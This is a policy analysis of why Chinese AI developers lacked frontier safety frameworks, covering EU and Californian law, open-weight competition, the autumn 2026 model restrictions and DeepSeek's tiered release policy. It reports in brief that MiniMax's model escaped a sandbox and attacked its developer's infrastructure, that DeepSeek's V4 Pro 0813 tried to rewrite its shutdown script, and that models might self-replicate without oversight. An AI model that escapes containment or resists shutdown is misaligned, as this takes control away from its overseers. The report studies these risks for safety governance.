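A published framework can help a company win the trust of foreign regulators, customers, investors and staff. A third explanation for the missing frameworks is that Chinese developers had less of this trust to gain than their American rivals. Foreign governments objected to these developers for reasons that a framework doesn't address, and many of their foreign users never dealt with the companies at all.

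### What foreign governments objected to

The governments that restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 worried mainly about data. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices over its handling of data. NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use it. DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored user data in China, where the law obliges companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies.

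Berlin's data protection commissioner later asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app from their stores, saying it unlawfully sent German users' personal data to China. The request came after DeepSeek failed to respond to the commissioner, Maruccia reported in *Germany asks Apple and Google to ban DeepSeek over illegal data transfers*. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, found security and censorship risks in DeepSeek's models, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*.

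Even the best safety framework in the industry would not have settled the complaints about data and censorship, because DeepSeek would still have stored user data in China, answered to Chinese courts and trained its models to avoid content that China prohibits. A regulator who objects to those practices has no reason to lift a ban because the company also tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

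Some of the criticism concerned misuse. CSIS cited a Cisco test in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%. CSIS suggested that foreign governments could ban models whose developers neglect safety. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's rules on general-purpose models, was also concerned about DeepSeek. Its concerns included misuse by "malicious actors", government surveillance and military applications, according to MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*.

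A published framework would have partly addressed these concerns. DeepSeek could have improved its result in Cisco's test without publishing anything, by training the model to refuse more requests. For a regulator worried about both misuse and surveillance, a framework would have addressed only the worry about misuse.

### Customers, investors and staff

Foreign companies adopted Chinese models without waiting for their developers to publish safety frameworks. In October 2026, regulators feared that companies were taking on serious risks by using cheaper Chinese AI tools, or open-source software that relies heavily on Chinese AI (Hodge, 2026, *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*). Some companies may have done so without knowing it, and they would not have asked the developer for a safety policy.

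Even customers who deliberately choose DeepSeek's model can avoid dealing with the company. TextCortex's *DeepSeek V4 Pro EU Deployment* advertises access to the model from data centres in Frankfurt, with a guarantee that all data stays within the EU. They contract with TextCortex, which can answer the objection about data transfers better than DeepSeek could.

Hosting the model in Frankfurt does not change what it can do, however. Once customers no longer have to worry about where their data goes, their remaining questions are about the model itself, and DeepSeek can answer those better than the host can. A careful customer might therefore value a safety framework from DeepSeek more when another company runs the model. But DeepSeek has little commercial reason to publish one if the host collects the fee.

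Investors may have discouraged publication. According to Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, risk reports can help American companies raise money, but Chinese companies tend to keep quiet because models that look risky struggle to gain acceptance from Chinese regulators and investors. This strengthens the explanation, because publishing would then hurt developers at home as well as bring them little benefit abroad. However, it rests on the opinions of a few experts, not on evidence of how investors reacted to any disclosure.

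On 19 November 2026, two weeks before DeepSeek published its policy, Yicai asked in a headline whether the company had completed a funding round of around 100 billion yuan, and reported that the names of 31 backers had emerged. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive, kept control. A company with dozens of new outside investors has more people to reassure than one funded by its founder's hedge fund. But the investors had apparently agreed to invest before they could read the policy, so DeepSeek did not need it to attract them.

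Z.ai and MiniMax have had public shareholders for longer, because their shares trade in Hong Kong. Companies that list there have to warn investors about risks to the business. But a company can explain whether a scandal or a new law could reduce its profits without including what a framework would, such as the test result that would stop a release. By the middle of 2026, Z.ai was listed and still had no framework.

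A framework could help a company recruit researchers who worry about severe risks, including Chinese researchers who might otherwise work abroad. But there is hardly any evidence about whether staff want one, and no employee of the eight developers is known to have publicly demanded one.

### Whether Californian and European law applies

Foreign law could give a developer a reason to write a framework even if it did not care about its reputation. California's Senate Bill 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, to publish a framework. The law does not exempt foreign companies or open-weight models, and it counts making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment.

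Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu easily exceed the revenue threshold, but smaller developers may not. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer exceeds the computing threshold, because companies don't disclose how much computing power they use. California would also have to establish jurisdiction over the company, which would be easier if the company had offices or paying customers in the state than if Californians had only downloaded its model weights.

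The EU's AI Act is broader, covering companies outside the EU if they supply AI systems to the European market or if organisations in the EU use the output, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*. The duties on severe risks, however, apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

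The Act exempts developers that release models under an open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. DeepSeek has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train V4, so it is unclear whether V4 is over the limit, as the website Tech Jacks Solutions noted. The Act also allows extra time for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. This applies to R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, but not to V4, which came later.

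A developer can comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists none of the eight Chinese developers as signatories, either to the whole code or to its safety chapter. A company could have accepted the rules on severe risks without those on copyright, as xAI did by signing only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary and has no deadline, but companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

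Even a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice does not have to publish its whole framework. According to an unofficial online copy of the code (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), a signatory must adopt a framework, notify the AI Office and publish a summary "as necessary". A Chinese developer could therefore meet its European duties mainly by sending documents to Brussels, so the lack of a public framework does not prove that it broke European law.

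The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, examine models, impose fines and order a provider to take a model off the market, although such an order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the office expected providers to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some of the Asian recipients may have been Chinese.

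### DeepSeek's European vocabulary

The wording of DeepSeek's December 2026 policy suggests that European rules had some influence. Chinese institutions had usually written about "frontier" risks, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI used that word in the title of their model framework. According to National Business Daily, DeepSeek noted that people call the risks either systemic or frontier, and chose "systemic risk" as its term for both. That is the legal term in the EU's AI Act, where it means a risk specific to the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market. DeepSeek uses it for severe risks anywhere.

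DeepSeek's four risk areas also match the four that the code of practice requires signatories to consider. The table compares the code's definitions with 刘's account of DeepSeek's descriptions.

| Risk area | EU code of practice | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Chemical and biological risks |
| Cyberattacks | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including lower barriers to entry for malicious actors | Lower barriers to entry for malicious actors |
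| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting | Manipulating behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion, deception and similar means |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | People can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model |

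DeepSeek's descriptions of manipulation and loss of control are so close to those in the European code that someone probably worked from the code or from a document based on it. DeepSeek also explains that systemic risk depends on how a model tends to behave, what resources it can use and where people deploy it, as well as on its capabilities. The code likewise separates a model's capabilities from its "propensities" (its tendencies) and "affordances" (the tools and circumstances that let it act).

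American frameworks are a less likely model for DeepSeek's list. The automation of AI research is among the risks they cover most often, but DeepSeek has no separate area for it, and the code treats it partly as a source of loss of control.

A Chinese source, Concordia AI, explains some details of DeepSeek's policy better than the code does. The policy leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, as did the evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. Concordia AI's report is itself called a "systemic risk assessment". It covers the risk areas in the same order as DeepSeek's policy, from cyberattacks to loss of control, while the code starts with weapons and puts loss of control second. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

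Concordia AI, DeepSeek's evaluator, could have brought the European wording to DeepSeek. In 2026 the EU's AI Office selected Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators, so it knew the European rules well. DeepSeek may have adopted useful definitions from Concordia without thinking about EU regulators.

The evaluation does not look like an attempt to satisfy the code in full. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 summary of the rules, signatories must in most cases bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, which can include access to a model's internal activity. Concordia AI's API access fell short of that, but its tests without guardrails partly met the code's requirement that evaluators can use versions with few safety measures.

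DeepSeek gave another reason for its policy in the passage that National Business Daily quoted. It wrote that models had become much more capable and that a growing body of research suggested the most advanced ones might be able to cause systemic consequences. The policy's similarities to the code are good evidence that DeepSeek took some of the wording from it, but only weak evidence that DeepSeek published the policy to please European regulators.

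### How developers responded to foreign pressure

If foreign reputation drives publication, the incentive to publish should have grown as more people abroad used Chinese models. Yicai reported in a headline on 30 November 2026 that Chinese models received nine times as many weekly calls as foreign ones and had led for 31 weeks in a row. The comparison probably covers only part of the market, such as calls through one platform, and it does not separate foreign users from Chinese ones. Still, the lead began at about the end of April, seven months before DeepSeek published its policy. No other leading Chinese developer is known to have followed.

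Wider foreign use could also have weakened the incentive to publish a framework, because developers whose models spread quickly without one had good reason to think that customers did not require it. Growth in foreign use could therefore make a company more or less likely to publish a framework, depending on whether regulators or customers matter more to it.

Bad publicity had no quick effect either. Chang and Hsiao reported that in 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight, and singled out versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek released its policy five months after receiving an F in the Future of Life Institute's index.

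This explanation has the most difficulty accounting for the companies' behaviour. Z.ai paid the most attention to foreign opinion, judging by its signature at Seoul and its answers to the institute's survey, yet it had no framework. DeepSeek signed nothing at Seoul, ignored the survey and did not reply to the Berlin commissioner, yet it published one first. Mistral's lack of a framework suggests that even closeness to European regulators did not guarantee one.

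Foreign law fits DeepSeek's timing better than reputation does. DeepSeek published four months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers and just over three months after the first requests for information. A company that had received or expected such a request would have had a practical reason to put its risk management in writing. But the AI Act also applies to Alibaba and the other developers that supply the European market, so European enforcement alone does not explain why DeepSeek published before them.

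## How open-weight competition affects the decision to publish

A developer that competes by releasing weights quickly has more to lose from a frontier safety framework than one that sells access to a hosted model. If a test finds a dangerous capability, the host can usually add safeguards and keep selling, while the open developer may have to withhold the model. This fourth explanation for the missing frameworks is plausible in China, where all eight developers have released open weights. But in autumn 2026 four of them restricted their newest models, though no known framework required it. They may have been more willing to restrict a model than to commit to doing so in advance.

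### Why a framework costs an open developer more

If a test shows that a new model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, a developer that hosts the model can filter requests, ban suspicious accounts or open the model to a few vetted customers first. A developer cannot enforce these safeguards on copies that others download and run themselves, so a company that plans to publish the weights has to deal with the danger beforehand. Its main options are to alter the model, for example by removing some of the training data, to delay the release, or to withhold the weights.

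Each option hurts an open developer commercially. Altering the model may damage useful skills, because a programmer repairing a flaw must first find it, just as an attacker does. Delaying the release gives rivals time to release something better. A company that withholds the weights gives up the free distribution that attracted many of its users.

Publishing the rule also limits how a company can respond to competitors. A company can quietly relax an internal rule when a rival is about to release a stronger model. If the rule is public, the company has to either accept a delay to its own release or let outsiders see it break its promise.

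Competition is a stronger reason not to publish a framework when a company's models are close to its thresholds. Chinese models lagged well behind American ones in 2023, so a threshold for severe harm would rarely have delayed a release. Competition therefore explains the absence of frameworks better in 2026 than in the early years. Even in the early years, though, a company may have avoided a commitment that it expected to become more restrictive.

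### Why each company may wait for the other

Competition can keep companies from making safety commitments even if all of them would be better off making them together. Suppose two imaginary developers, X and Y, release the weights of similar models every few months. Each has to decide whether to promise publicly to withhold weights that fail a safety test. The table gives invented scores for how well each company would do over the next few years.

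| | Y commits | Y does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| **X commits** | X 8, Y 8 | X 3, Y 7 |
| **X does not commit** | X 7, Y 3 | X 6, Y 6 |

If both commit, both face occasional delays, but neither loses many users to the other. They also reduce the chance of a serious accident that leads the government to ban open releases, so both do better than if neither had committed. If only X commits, users move to Y whenever X delays a model, and one of Y's releases could still cause a ban that hurts both.

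If X were sure that Y would commit, X would commit too, because it would get 8 rather than the 7 it would get by staying silent. If Y stays silent, X does better by staying silent, because it gets 6 rather than the 3 it would get by committing alone. Y is in the same position, so each may wait indefinitely for the other.

The outcome also depends on how much a company gains from its rival's restraint. If the silent company scored 9 instead of 7, it would stay silent even after its rival had committed, and only a rule binding both companies would change its behaviour.

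American companies have attached similar conditions to a more drastic step, slowing or pausing frontier development. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for having that option. But they wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and none committed to going first. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again opposed a pause by American companies alone, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

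These American companies had nevertheless published frameworks, although some made their pledges to pause depend on what competitors did. A Chinese developer could have published a framework with the same kind of escape clause. The two-company example therefore better explains why a company would avoid a strict commitment than why it would publish nothing.

### Why Chinese developers release weights

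Open weights helped Chinese developers win users abroad. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. That month, 63% of the new adapted models posted there were based on Chinese models. Users liked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even when other models performed better.

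The developers hope that some of these users will later pay for other products. Alibaba can sell them cloud computing. Qwen's users include Singapore's national AI programme, which chose it as the basis for its main language model. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so attention from outside developers matters more to them, and a delayed release probably hurts them more too.

A shortage of computing power pushed companies in the same direction. The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that limited access to chips makes it hard for a company to serve its users while training its next model. When other organisations run the weights, they supply the chips. A Chinese developer that withheld a popular model's weights for safety reasons might lack the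 chips to serve everyone who would otherwise have downloaded them.

Safety tests also need computing power. MiniMax wrote that it had run into limits on several kinds of chip while building its M4 model, and that evaluation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) take up 30–40% of its research and development computing. MiniMax was referring to evaluation in general, but thorough tests for severe risks would have to share the same chips.

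Competition among Chinese developers made it harder to keep models proprietary. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek also loosened their licences. Alibaba had limited some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025, both released their next major models under licences that allow almost any use.

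Companies now publish weights very soon after a launch. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July at the latest. It again allowed itself eleven days for the successor, K3.1 Pro, promising on its Kimi website to release the weights by 4 November. Outsiders can test a model during this interval. The wording of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) indicates that the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI examined K3 before its weights were released. But eleven days is little time to find a dangerous capability, retrain the model and test it again, so a framework that required these steps could easily disrupt the schedule.

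The Chinese state also encouraged openness. Its 2017 national AI plan supported open-source development, and some local governments now offer money and other help to AI projects that work with open-source communities. Beijing's city government publicised Kimi K3 in Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness".

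Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts were already warning that month that the government might soon change its approach. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026). The article did not mention whether publishing a model's weights would count as an export.

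The possibility of a ban on open-weight releases gives open-weight developers a reason to publish frameworks, even if they fear the commercial cost. A company that can show officials a convincing rule for withholding dangerous weights has a better argument for being allowed to release the rest.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

Between late October and early December 2026, Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax each restricted a new flagship model.

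| Model | Change to the model | Weights | Stated reason for closure or delay | Rule behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed cyber data from training | Promised within eleven days | Not closed | An aim limited to cyber capability |
| Tencent's Hy4 | Removed offensive cyber content from training data | Released after 16 days | Not closed | A general promise of responsible release |
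| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Removed data meant to improve attack skills | Closed | None reported | None known |
| MiniMax's M4 | Restricted some capabilities in the public version | Delayed | Safety | None known |

Moonshot gave the fullest explanation. While training K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

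To measure the effect of the restrictions, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. Given the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, the model had to make the program run code chosen by the model. A version trained without the restrictions succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version for release succeeded on 81.0%. The restrictions doubled the failure rate, but the restricted model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

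Few developers publish a comparison like this one, which shows the limits of filtering. General coding skill is enough for many attacks. Anyone with the weights could also retrain the model on security material, although Moonshot's figures do not show how much of the lost ability this would restore.

Moonshot also said it aims not to publish the weights of a model that is better at hacking than any existing one, AsiaOne reported. The company said that K3.1 Pro was still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. The principle comes closer to a framework than anything in the other three announcements, because it connects a dangerous capability to a decision about release. But Moonshot stated it as an aim, in a launch post for a single model. It does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and it does not commit the company to any particular test for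 future models.

The limit rises whenever a competitor releases a more capable model, so a company that stays slightly behind the leaders would never have to withhold anything. The comparison also leaves out the guardrails around hosted proprietary models. Moonshot responded to misuse concerns by arguing that open models help defenders inspect their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. That benefit is real, but attackers can use the same model on programs that nobody has repaired yet.

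Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release its own model's weights. Tencent removed material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing from the training data, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). The company's safety staff found no sign that the model increased the risk of hacking and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Tencent promised to publish a report on the tests with the weights. It released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

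Tencent said it filtered the data for safety reasons, and it kept the model open. It said it was committed to "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release", but did not name a test result that would stop a release. In its press release, Tencent emphasised safeguards against cyber and biological risks. It also presented Hy4's progress towards "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, as an achievement, although many published frameworks list the automation of AI research as a severe risk.

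Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing its weights, although it had released the weights of earlier Qwen flagships. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), the company kept training data on finding and fixing software flaws but removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

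Neither Stan nor Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported why Alibaba closed the model, so these measures do not establish that it did so for safety. Alibaba had an obvious commercial motive, because it charges for access to Qwen4-Max through its own cloud. It promised to make smaller versions available soon. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models carry out computer tasks, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. The benchmark does not measure danger, but the model Alibaba withheld was evidently not more capable than its open rivals in every respect.

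Commercial interests can also lead developers to restrict openness through licence terms. The newsletter issue *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 under a licence that puts commercial obligations on companies that sell access to the model as a service. The licence protects Moonshot's income but does not stop an attacker from using the model.

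MiniMax had the most alarming test results. In its evaluations, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks. It also found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. According to Ma, the model combined several vulnerabilities to escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its internal defences in response. It also restricted some capabilities in the public version and offered them separately to a limited number of Chinese research institutions.

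MiniMax also delayed releasing M4's weights because of concerns about breaking encryption, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. The company's head of AI safety said an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, the American standards agency. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes the broken ciphers to a separate model, MIM, which only vetted researchers may use. Both accounts say MiniMax weakened the public model, but it is unclear how much of the code-breaking ability M4 itself has.

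Two weeks earlier, MiniMax had published papers and code for attacks it had found on experimental encryption schemes with the help of an internal model, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). This is consistent with the later delay, because cryptographers normally publish attacks on experimental schemes so that nobody adopts a weak one, whereas a model that can find new attacks could also help someone break a system already in use.

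The M4 decision is very close to what a frontier safety framework would require. MiniMax tested for a dangerous capability, found one, gave a small group access and withheld the weights. It had promised at Seoul to publish a framework, but it is not known to have published the rule behind this decision. Outsiders do not know what has to change before MiniMax releases the weights, or whether it would treat the next model with similar results the same way.

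Ma quotes Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who described the new restrictions as "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems". That description overstates what these four companies have done. Outsiders can use a threshold only if it is public before the test, and MiniMax, Tencent and Alibaba announced only what they had done with one model.

The restrictions support the idea that the companies wanted to keep their discretion, since they accepted some commercial cost but none gave up the freedom to decide differently next time. The others may also have found it easier to restrict their models once Moonshot had done so, as in the two-company example. But all four were working at a time of AI-driven cyberattacks and proposed export controls, and Alibaba and Tencent had probably prepared their training data before Moonshot's announcement.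 The order of the launches is therefore weak evidence that one company's restraint led to another's.

### Open developers outside China

Competition over open weights does not seem to prevent companies from publishing frameworks, since open developers outside China have published them. Meta, whose open Llama models many Chinese laboratories first built on, was among the companies with a published framework in METR's December 2025 comparison. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute graded that framework C-minus in 2026. OpenAI also had a framework and released gpt-oss-120b, the highest-ranked American open-weight model on a popular leaderboard in December 2025.

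Neither Meta nor OpenAI depends on open weights as much as a Chinese start-up does. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and OpenAI sells access to closed models, so both can afford to delay an open release. Webster wrote in August 2026 that American companies were keeping even their less advanced models closed, which makes Meta a better comparison for 2025 than for late 2026.

Mistral is closer to the Chinese start-ups. In December 2025, Mistral Large 3 was the only model from outside China and the United States among the top 25 open models on the same leaderboard. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral by June 2026, although the company had signed the Seoul commitments. This fits the idea that a company built around open weights avoids rules about releasing them. But the institute also found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down severe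 risks, which could by itself explain the absence of a framework.

Meta has released open weights and published a framework, so a company can do both. The lack of a framework is also not unique to Chinese developers, since France's Mistral has not published one either. This comparison covers too few companies to show how strongly open-weight competition discourages publication.

The explanation fits Baidu less well. Baidu kept its flagship models closed until June 2025, so it could have published a framework without endangering an open release. METR's comparison six months later included no framework from Baidu. Baidu must have had some other reason for not publishing one during those years, and the same reason may have applied to its open-weight competitors.

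DeepSeek is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. It owes much of its reputation to open weights, yet it was the first of the eight known to publish a framework, and that framework sets stricter safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models. If the explanation were right, an open developer should be most reluctant to make that kind of commitment.

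## How DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy works

DeepSeek decides whether to release a model's weights mainly by comparing its dangerous abilities with those of models that people can already use. If a new model is weaker than the best open-weight model in every area of risk, DeepSeek can release the weights through its ordinary process. If the new model matches the leading hosted models in any area, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show that the remaining risk is safely below a red line.

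DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of the policy in the "Transparency Center" on its website, and 程 gives the fullest account of it. The policy also covers hosted services, but its most detailed rules concern open weights. DeepSeek says it will keep releasing weights because this speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect its models, allows organisations to keep their data under local control, and reduces dependence on any single system. According to 赵, the policy's stated purpose is to manage the risks of open release and preserve the benefits, without treating openness itself as a risk.

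### What DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek looks for severe risks in four areas. A model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, contribute to chemical or biological harm, or manipulate people on a large scale, or people might lose control of it. Loss of control, Zhao reports, includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power, or resist changes to their goals. It also includes models that create or improve other AI systems on their own, so it covers at least part of what American developers call the automation of AI research.

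In each area, the evaluators ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The answer to the last question depends on how DeepSeek distributes the model, so the company approves hosted services and open weights separately, as ChinaTechNews points out.

Before releasing weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the service's guardrails. Press accounts differ on how widely this rule applies. 程 lists it as a condition for middle-tier models, whereas 刘 and 赵 report that it covers every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to release. The wider rule makes more sense because downloaded models lack those guardrails, whatever their tier.

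The evaluators then estimate the risk of each type of harm, recording its severity, its likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, and the model's "marginal" and "cumulative" contributions. The marginal contribution is the danger this model adds to what is already available, and the cumulative contribution is presumably the danger that builds up over a series of releases.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models available only through a hosted service. It uses the comparison to assign the model a tier for each risk area.

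| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, test without guardrails, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
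| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | Show through a red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, record it internally, and get the committee's approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek compares the risk that remains after safeguards with its red lines. The analysis draws on current research, including the red-line categories in the Chinese model framework. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

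DeepSeek assigns the tiers separately and ignores the model's overall ranking. A model that is mediocre on average can still be the best available at one dangerous task.

### A worked example

Suppose DeepSeek has built a model that is unusually good at hacking. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more dangerous capabilities. In practice, DeepSeek may not give each area a single score.

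| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 78 | 66 | 75 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 41 | 52 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 48 | 55 | 63 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 38 | 50 | L1 |

The new model averages 49, compared with 53 for the open-weight scores and 65 for the hosted ones, so its average doesn't look unusual. Under DeepSeek's policy, however, the cyber score is enough to put the release of the weights under the L3 rule.

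DeepSeek considers the hosted service first. There, it can block requests to attack live systems and ban accounts that keep making them, so it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and puts the model online.

The evaluators turn the guardrails off when they test whether a model's weights can be released. Suppose DeepSeek's red line is breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and the tested model does so in 3 of 20 attempts on a simulated network. The evaluators conclude that there is no safety margin, and DeepSeek withholds the weights.

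According to the Chinese news site iFeng, DeepSeek can respond to an unacceptable risk by pausing the release, switching to a different version of the model or removing the dangerous capability. In this example, DeepSeek removes hacking material from the training data and retrains the model. The cyber score drops to 70, which is below the hosted model's 75 but still above the open-weight model's 66, so the new version is L2.

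DeepSeek carries out another red-line analysis and repeats the tests without guardrails. This time the model fails all 20 attempts. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that succeeds on 14% of attempts would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time. The ethics committee has to decide whether the margin is wide enough given this uncertainty. It might first let a few security teams use the weights.

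If the committee approves the release, DeepSeek publishes the weights with a model card. In the card, the company states that it assessed the model under the policy and names the risk areas covered. Readers would learn that the model passed, but might not learn how close it came to the red line.

### The ethics committee

DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee supervises the policy and must approve the release of any weights rated L2 or above. 刘 reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when necessary.

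DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from the teams that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. This should make it harder for a product manager with a launch date to pressure the people running the tests. The protection is weaker in the committee, where product staff and managers help decide. Press accounts do not mention a veto for the safety members, or a rule that prevents the company's leadership from overruling the committee.

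The committee's control also depends on the tier that the evaluators assign. If they rate a model L1, its weights do not need the committee's approval. Mistakenly rating a borderline L2 model as L1 could therefore remove both the red-line analysis and the committee's review.

The committee's name closely resembles that of the review committees in China's rules on science and technology ethics. If DeepSeek created the committee to comply with those rules, it added a safety role to a body it already needed.

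### How V4 Pro 0813 would fare

DeepSeek had already released the weights of V4 Pro 0813 when it published the policy, and no account assigns the model a tier. Concordia AI's evaluation provides a basis for a reasonable guess at the tier. It rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the strongest open-weight models in all five areas tested. These areas match the four in DeepSeek's policy, except that Concordia AI assessed chemical and biological risks separately.

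If DeepSeek accepted these results, V4 Pro 0813 would apparently be L1 throughout. The company could then release it without a red-line analysis or a committee decision, even though the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script. This is an inference that depends on what the tiers measure.

The press accounts differ again on the definition of L1. 刘 says an L1 model has less *capability* than the strongest open-weight model, while 程 says it poses less *risk*. If DeepSeek compares only capability, V4 Pro 0813 stays in L1 however often it resists being shut down, because it has little ability to copy itself or act covertly for long. If DeepSeek compares risk, a strong tendency to resist shutdown could put the model in a higher tier than its abilities alone would.

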